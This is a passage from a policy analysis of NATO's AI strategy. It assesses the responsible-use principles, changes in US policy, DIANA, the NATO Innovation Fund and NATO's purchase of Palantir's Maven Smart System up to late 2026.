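This argument does not require NATO to punish anyone, because an Ally that wants others to use its data has a reason to follow the rules. Herzog and Kunertova add that governments and companies hoping for NATO's support for their innovation projects may also be more willing to comply. But both incentives work only if the rules are specific enough to check. Two armies that each consider their testing "appropriate" may have tested quite different things. The missing certification standard therefore weakens the best reply to the objection about enforcement.

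### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The concern about Allies ignoring the principles became more pressing after the revision. In its November 2026 brief, ICDS argues that NATO's cohesion on AI had depended on American leadership. The United States had promoted international norms for the responsible use of AI, including by armed forces. European Allies assumed that it would stay within the common principles and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from American suppliers would comply with them.

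ICDS reports that US policy changed direction in the second Trump administration, citing National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 and the Pentagon's new AI strategy. The memorandum calls for the armed forces to adopt frontier AI faster and for models to be protected from Chinese influence, and the strategy has similar objectives. ICDS sees a clear cultural gap between the United States, which increasingly puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, and Europeans, who concentrate on making AI safe, transparent and accountable.

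The two objectives that ICDS takes from the memorandum do not conflict with any of the six principles. NATO has wanted faster adoption since 2021, and protecting models from a rival fits its aim of protecting Allied AI. The rejection of regulatory constraints could conflict with the principles, depending on which constraints Washington drops. Cutting procurement paperwork would be compatible with them, but fielding systems without testing them for their intended use would breach the reliability principle. ICDS makes a reasonable case that American priorities have changed, but that is not yet evidence that a particular American system violates the principles.

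The principles formally remain in place. On 30 November 2026, NATO still listed all six and described the Review Board as the focal point of its work on responsible AI. NATO could repeal the principles only if every Ally agreed, although any Ally can depart from them in practice without approval. A European government that buys an American system containing AI would have no published NATO certificate to consult and would have to find out for itself how the supplier tested the system.

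## AI adoption, DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund

NATO's 2021 goals for AI included faster adoption, interoperability, a skilled workforce, secure data, and regular high-level dialogues with technology companies. DIANA, which Allied leaders had agreed to launch four months before the strategy, has only a small part in the public summary. NATO wrote that national AI test centres under DIANA "could" support its work.

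National armed forces do not publish full lists of the AI they use, so most of the public evidence on AI adoption since the 2021 strategy concerns the NATO Enterprise.

### What NATO was using by July 2024

In October 2022, NATO's list of areas for AI included cyber defence and imagery analysis. By 2023 NATO had doubled the list. According to *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2023*, it was also working on AI and data tools for situational awareness, assessing the information environment (roughly, what people publish and share), and protecting undersea infrastructure such as cables and pipelines.

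The longer list suggests wider interest but doesn't show its scale, because NATO published it without naming systems or giving user numbers. "Efforts to implement and adopt" could mean anything from a first meeting with a supplier to a tool that analysts use every day. Research was easier to count, with 38 continuing activities on AI at NATO's Science and Technology Organization in 2023, as many as on big data and more than on any other emerging technology.

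In *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), NATO's Joint Warfare Centre described the Maven software, which NATO bought in March 2025, as the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting. NATO's commanders therefore had no such system in July 2024. The Enterprise probably had a collection of analysis and support tools by then, closer to what the 2021 summary calls mission support than to operations.

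### Data, companies and interoperability

In October 2022 NATO approved its first vision for digital transformation, which it wants to achieve by 2030, and defence ministers chose priority areas for advanced data analysis. At the Vilnius summit in July 2023 the Allies endorsed a strategy for carrying it out, and NATO then began work on the quality, security and standardisation of its data. In its revised AI strategy, NATO still described good data as a precondition for reliable AI and did not claim to have it.

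NATO had also promised regular high-level dialogues with technology companies. It already had an annual NATO-Industry Forum and a permanent advisory group of defence industry associations, but Herzog and Kunertova found that neither allowed much real exchange with commercial firms, which develop most AI. The advisory group began 12 studies in 2023, and those NATO highlighted were on conventional subjects such as combat aircraft and defence against rockets and artillery.

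NATO's conference on responsible innovation, held in Brussels in November 2023, fits the promise of regular dialogues better. Experts from government, industry and academia attended and AI was on the agenda, but the conference was the first of its kind. The commitment had *partly held* by July 2024, because NATO met companies regularly but there is little sign that AI was a regular subject at political level.

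There is even less public evidence about interoperability. NATO runs a large annual exercise, CWIX, in which Allies test whether their systems can exchange information. There appears to be no public account from before July 2024 of several Allies' AI systems working together there or on operations. Armed forces might well keep such results secret, so the hope for interoperable AI cannot be judged from public evidence.

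### How DIANA works

DIANA tries to attract start-ups that have never worked for the armed forces. Allies identify a defence problem, called a challenge, and companies propose dual-use technologies that might help to solve it. DIANA gives each company it selects a grant (€100,000 in 2025) and takes no shares in return.

According to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025), the companies then join accelerator sites hosted by existing universities and research centres. They learn how to sell to both civilian and military customers, in a course that lasted six months in the first year. Mentors, including engineers, military users and procurement officials, advise them, and they can try out their products at DIANA's test centres. A few go on to a second phase, which in 2025 came with €300,000 and more help in finding military customers. DIANA can introduce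 a company to a buyer, but a defence ministry or a NATO agency still has to place the order.

DIANA took two years to set up. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed its charter in April 2022, and its board, with one member from each Ally, first met that October. DIANA opened a London office in March 2023 and published its first challenges in June. More than 1,300 applicants responded, over 90% of them start-ups or small and medium-sized companies, and DIANA selected 44.

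DIANA's first challenges concerned energy resilience, secure information sharing, and undersea sensing and surveillance. None was specifically about AI, though a company could use AI to address any of them. NATO said the companies worked in fields such as robotics, ocean sensors, quantum technologies and energy-generating textiles. There appears to be no public count of how many of the 44 companies worked on AI. They were still taking the course in March 2024, so DIANA could hardly have changed what Allied forces were using by July.

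DIANA's budget was another limit. Herzog and Kunertova put it at €50 million, compared with more than $4 billion a year for DARPA, the American defence research agency that NATO staff liken it to. They called DIANA's financial support almost symbolic and doubted that it could sustain a start-up dependent on a single product. The comparison with DARPA is a little unfair, since DARPA funds whole research programmes while DIANA mainly provides small grants and training. But it shows that DIANA could not make up for Allies that spent little on new technology themselves.

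### Did AI test centres appear?

Shephard Media's *NATO innovation programme doubles in size* (2024) reports that in March 2024 DIANA announced an expansion from 11 to 23 accelerator sites and from 90 to 182 test centres, across 28 Allied countries. NATO's *The Secretary General’s Annual Report 2024* (2025) reports that the combined number rose from around 90 to 200, but the lower figure seems to leave out the accelerator sites. DIANA did not have to build the test centres, because they are existing laboratories and test ranges that applied through their defence ministries. Some of the new ones were not due to start work until later in 2024.

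NATO (2024) named AI first among the fields that the larger network would cover. But its description of DIANA mentions no centre devoted to AI, and the test centres are for companies in DIANA's programmes to test their own products. This is narrower than the plan David van Weel described in December 2021 for centres where Allies could check AI against common standards. A start-up may improve its drone software by testing it at a DIANA centre, but the test does not help an Ally assess a different system it wants to buy.

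In the revised strategy, NATO still hoped for "key elements" of an alliance-wide arrangement for testing AI that would use DIANA's centres. It also wrote that Allied facilities needed to be able to determine whether an AI application was safe and followed the Principles of Responsible Use. The hope that test centres under DIANA would support NATO's work on AI *partly held*. The centres existed and AI was within their remit, but there is no public evidence that they tested AI for NATO or the Allies.

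### The NATO Innovation Fund

The NATO Innovation Fund invests in start-ups directly and through other venture capital funds, and can support a company for up to 15 years. It is separate from NATO, legally based in Luxembourg and managed from Amsterdam. A group of Allies established it at the Madrid summit in June 2022, and in July 2023 it closed its first fund at €1 billion, with contributions from 23 Allies.

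The eight Allies then outside the Fund included the United States, France and Canada. The American absence matters for AI because many of the leading AI companies are American. The Fund also gives priority to DIANA companies with headquarters in a participating country, so an American start-up could go through DIANA's accelerator in Boston or Seattle without getting that priority. The Fund's €1 billion over 15 years averages about €67 million a year across AI and every other technology it covers.

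The Fund made its first investments in June 2024, about a month before NATO revised the strategy. By then the participating Allies had provided the €1 billion that Jens Stoltenberg had expected in 2021, but the investments were too recent to have affected Allied forces.

### Why adoption was slow

Herzog and Kunertova's interviews with NATO officials help explain why so much was still at the planning stage. The officials worked on technology policy and knew the problems well, but they spoke in March 2023, three months before DIANA's first challenges. Herzog and Kunertova's account of DIANA's weaknesses was therefore partly prediction.

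NATO's 2021 Artificial Intelligence Strategy treated adopting a technology as a separate task from inventing it, and often the harder one. Commercial firms release new products within months, while military procurement takes years. New software also has to work with armies' older equipment, and their long-standing suppliers may not welcome competition. These problems are not unique to AI; European countries had similar delays in the 1980s with microchips for missile guidance.

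Specifications are also hard to write for a technology that is still changing. An army that describes what it wants too exactly may exclude something better, while one that is too vague may end up with a clever product that no unit can use. Herzog and Kunertova thought DIANA risked being too vague, because its staff might have to judge proposals much as a civilian science funder would.

NATO was also short of experts, which hurt its goal of a skilled workforce. It had moved specialists into technology policy from other parts of the organisation, leaving gaps there. NATO's leaders set up senior boards and outside advisory groups, but Herzog and Kunertova thought these might be too remote from the staff's daily work. They saw a greater need for "translators" who could explain engineering to political leaders and new equipment to soldiers.

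The United States spent several times more public and private money on emerging technology each year than all of Europe. This gap could reduce interoperability. If American forces adopt AI quickly and European forces do not, the two may find it harder to fight together, even though NATO as a whole has more AI.

Most of these obstacles lie with national governments, which NATO can advise but not compel.

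### The nine outcomes as a list of unfinished work

The revised strategy's nine outcomes are the best public indication of what NATO itself thought was incomplete in July 2024.

| Outcome in the revised strategy | What was probably unfinished |
|---|---|
| An increasing range of AI use cases and requirements for the NATO Enterprise | Turning trials into regular capabilities, which NATO wanted to speed up |
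| Measurable steps to integrate AI into Allied capabilities through defence planning | Any public way to measure adoption by national forces |
| An increasingly capable AI-ready workforce | Training and recruitment, including possible retraining and new job roles |
| A growing range of standards, templates and review processes | A full set of tools for responsible use |
| A deeper understanding of AI, based on monitoring of trends | Knowledge of newer technology, including how adversaries might use it |
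| Key elements of an alliance-wide system for testing AI | The system itself |
| Growing interoperability between all AI systems in the alliance | Systems that reliably work together |
| An increased contribution to norms and standards | NATO's influence outside the alliance |
| Measures to deal with AI's convergence with other new technologies | A plan for combinations such as AI with quantum technology |

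NATO described six of these with terms such as "increasing" and "deeper", which implies that it had already started on them. That may be diplomatic phrasing, since organisations rarely admit that they have not started. The wording on defence planning, testing and convergence instead refers to steps, elements and measures that NATO still had to create.

Defence planning matters most for adoption because it is NATO's main way of influencing what national forces buy. In this process, the Allies agree which forces and equipment each will provide, and NATO reviews whether they do. If the Allies accepted commitments on AI there, NATO could track adoption country by country. Nearly three years after the first strategy, NATO still listed such measurable steps as a goal.

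### DIANA and the Fund after the revision

Everything that follows happened after July 2024, so it does not affect the verdicts. DIANA reached full operating capability in June 2025, within the year that Mircea Geoană had predicted. It chose 72 companies from more than 2,600 proposals for its 2025 programme and moved 14 of them to the better-funded second phase (NATO DIANA, 2025). The following year it chose 150 companies from more than 3,600 proposals and moved 15 to the second phase (NATO DIANA, 2026), so the share advancing fell from about a fifth to a tenth.

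Grants of €100,000 to each of the 150 companies and €300,000 to each of the 15 would total about €19.5 million for 2026, which is very little by the standards of a defence budget. DIANA described the 15 companies' fields as cybersecurity, biotechnology, communication, uncrewed vehicles, space and maritime defence. Some of the companies surely use AI, but DIANA did not list it as a separate field.

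Contracts are a better test than numbers of companies. DIANA's managing director, James Appathurai, said in DSEI Gateway's *NATO DIANA* (2025), an article from the news service of a London arms fair, that companies had signed "a range of contracts" with governments. The article names one, from the Dutch defence ministry to Lobster Robotics for autonomous underwater vehicles. It also mentions critics who think DIANA has brought too few new products into use, much as Herzog and Kunertova had feared. One named contract is not conclusive, since companies may keep others quiet, but DIANA has good reason to publicise its successes.

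The Fund has grown more slowly. On 4 November 2026 its leaders met the North Atlantic Council, together with people from the private sector, to discuss how to strengthen defence innovation (NATO, 2026). The Brussels Times' *NATO’s €1 billion venture fund seeks cutting-edge tech for defence dominance* (2026) reported that 24 Allies then backed the Fund. Canada joined on 21 November as the 25th and the first from North America (Canada's Department of National Defence, *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund*, 2026). It had said since 2023 that it intended to join (Dina, *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m*, 2026). The United States is still not a member.

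With Canada's €64.6 million, the Fund has more than €1.1 billion in commitments, and it has invested in over 30 companies. AI is among its priorities, but *Canada to join NATO Innovation Fund with €64.6 million* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026) describes two companies as already active in Canada, and they make surveillance airships and space rockets. The Fund's president, Ari Jónsson, said the next step was to speed up the adoption of start-ups' technologies. Five years after the strategy, investors could find promising companies, but getting armed forces to buy from them was still difficult.

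### NATO buys Maven

NATO made its best-known AI purchase, the Maven Smart System, outside both DIANA and the Fund. Its communications agency, NCIA, completed the deal with the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025 (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). The software combines data from many sources, such as drones, and uses AI to help commanders follow a battle, make decisions and select targets. NATO bought it for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations.

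The purchase took six months, so it must have begun in about September 2024, after the revision. A representative of NATO's military headquarters told the defence publisher Janes that it was among the quickest in the alliance's history. In RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), an analyst called that speed "insane by defence standards", because software normally takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is often out of date by then.

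The purchase of Maven shows that NATO can buy AI quickly, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The Allies agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition, and nine of them were already using the system. An unknown start-up from DIANA's programme would have neither advantage. NATO also still had to learn how to use the software. After it was installed at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and at a command in the Netherlands, a British vice admiral told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre was still training its staff so that it could bring Maven into exercises.

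By July 2026 Palantir's Maven was fully operational for NATO, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), a short Dutch summary of a report by the broadcaster NOS. If more Allies buy Maven for their own forces, they may gain interoperability by using the same product, but they would depend more heavily on one American supplier. The Netherlands was still evaluating Maven in July, and France had recently stopped using Palantir in its intelligence service. Poland signed a contract for Maven in November, as Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.
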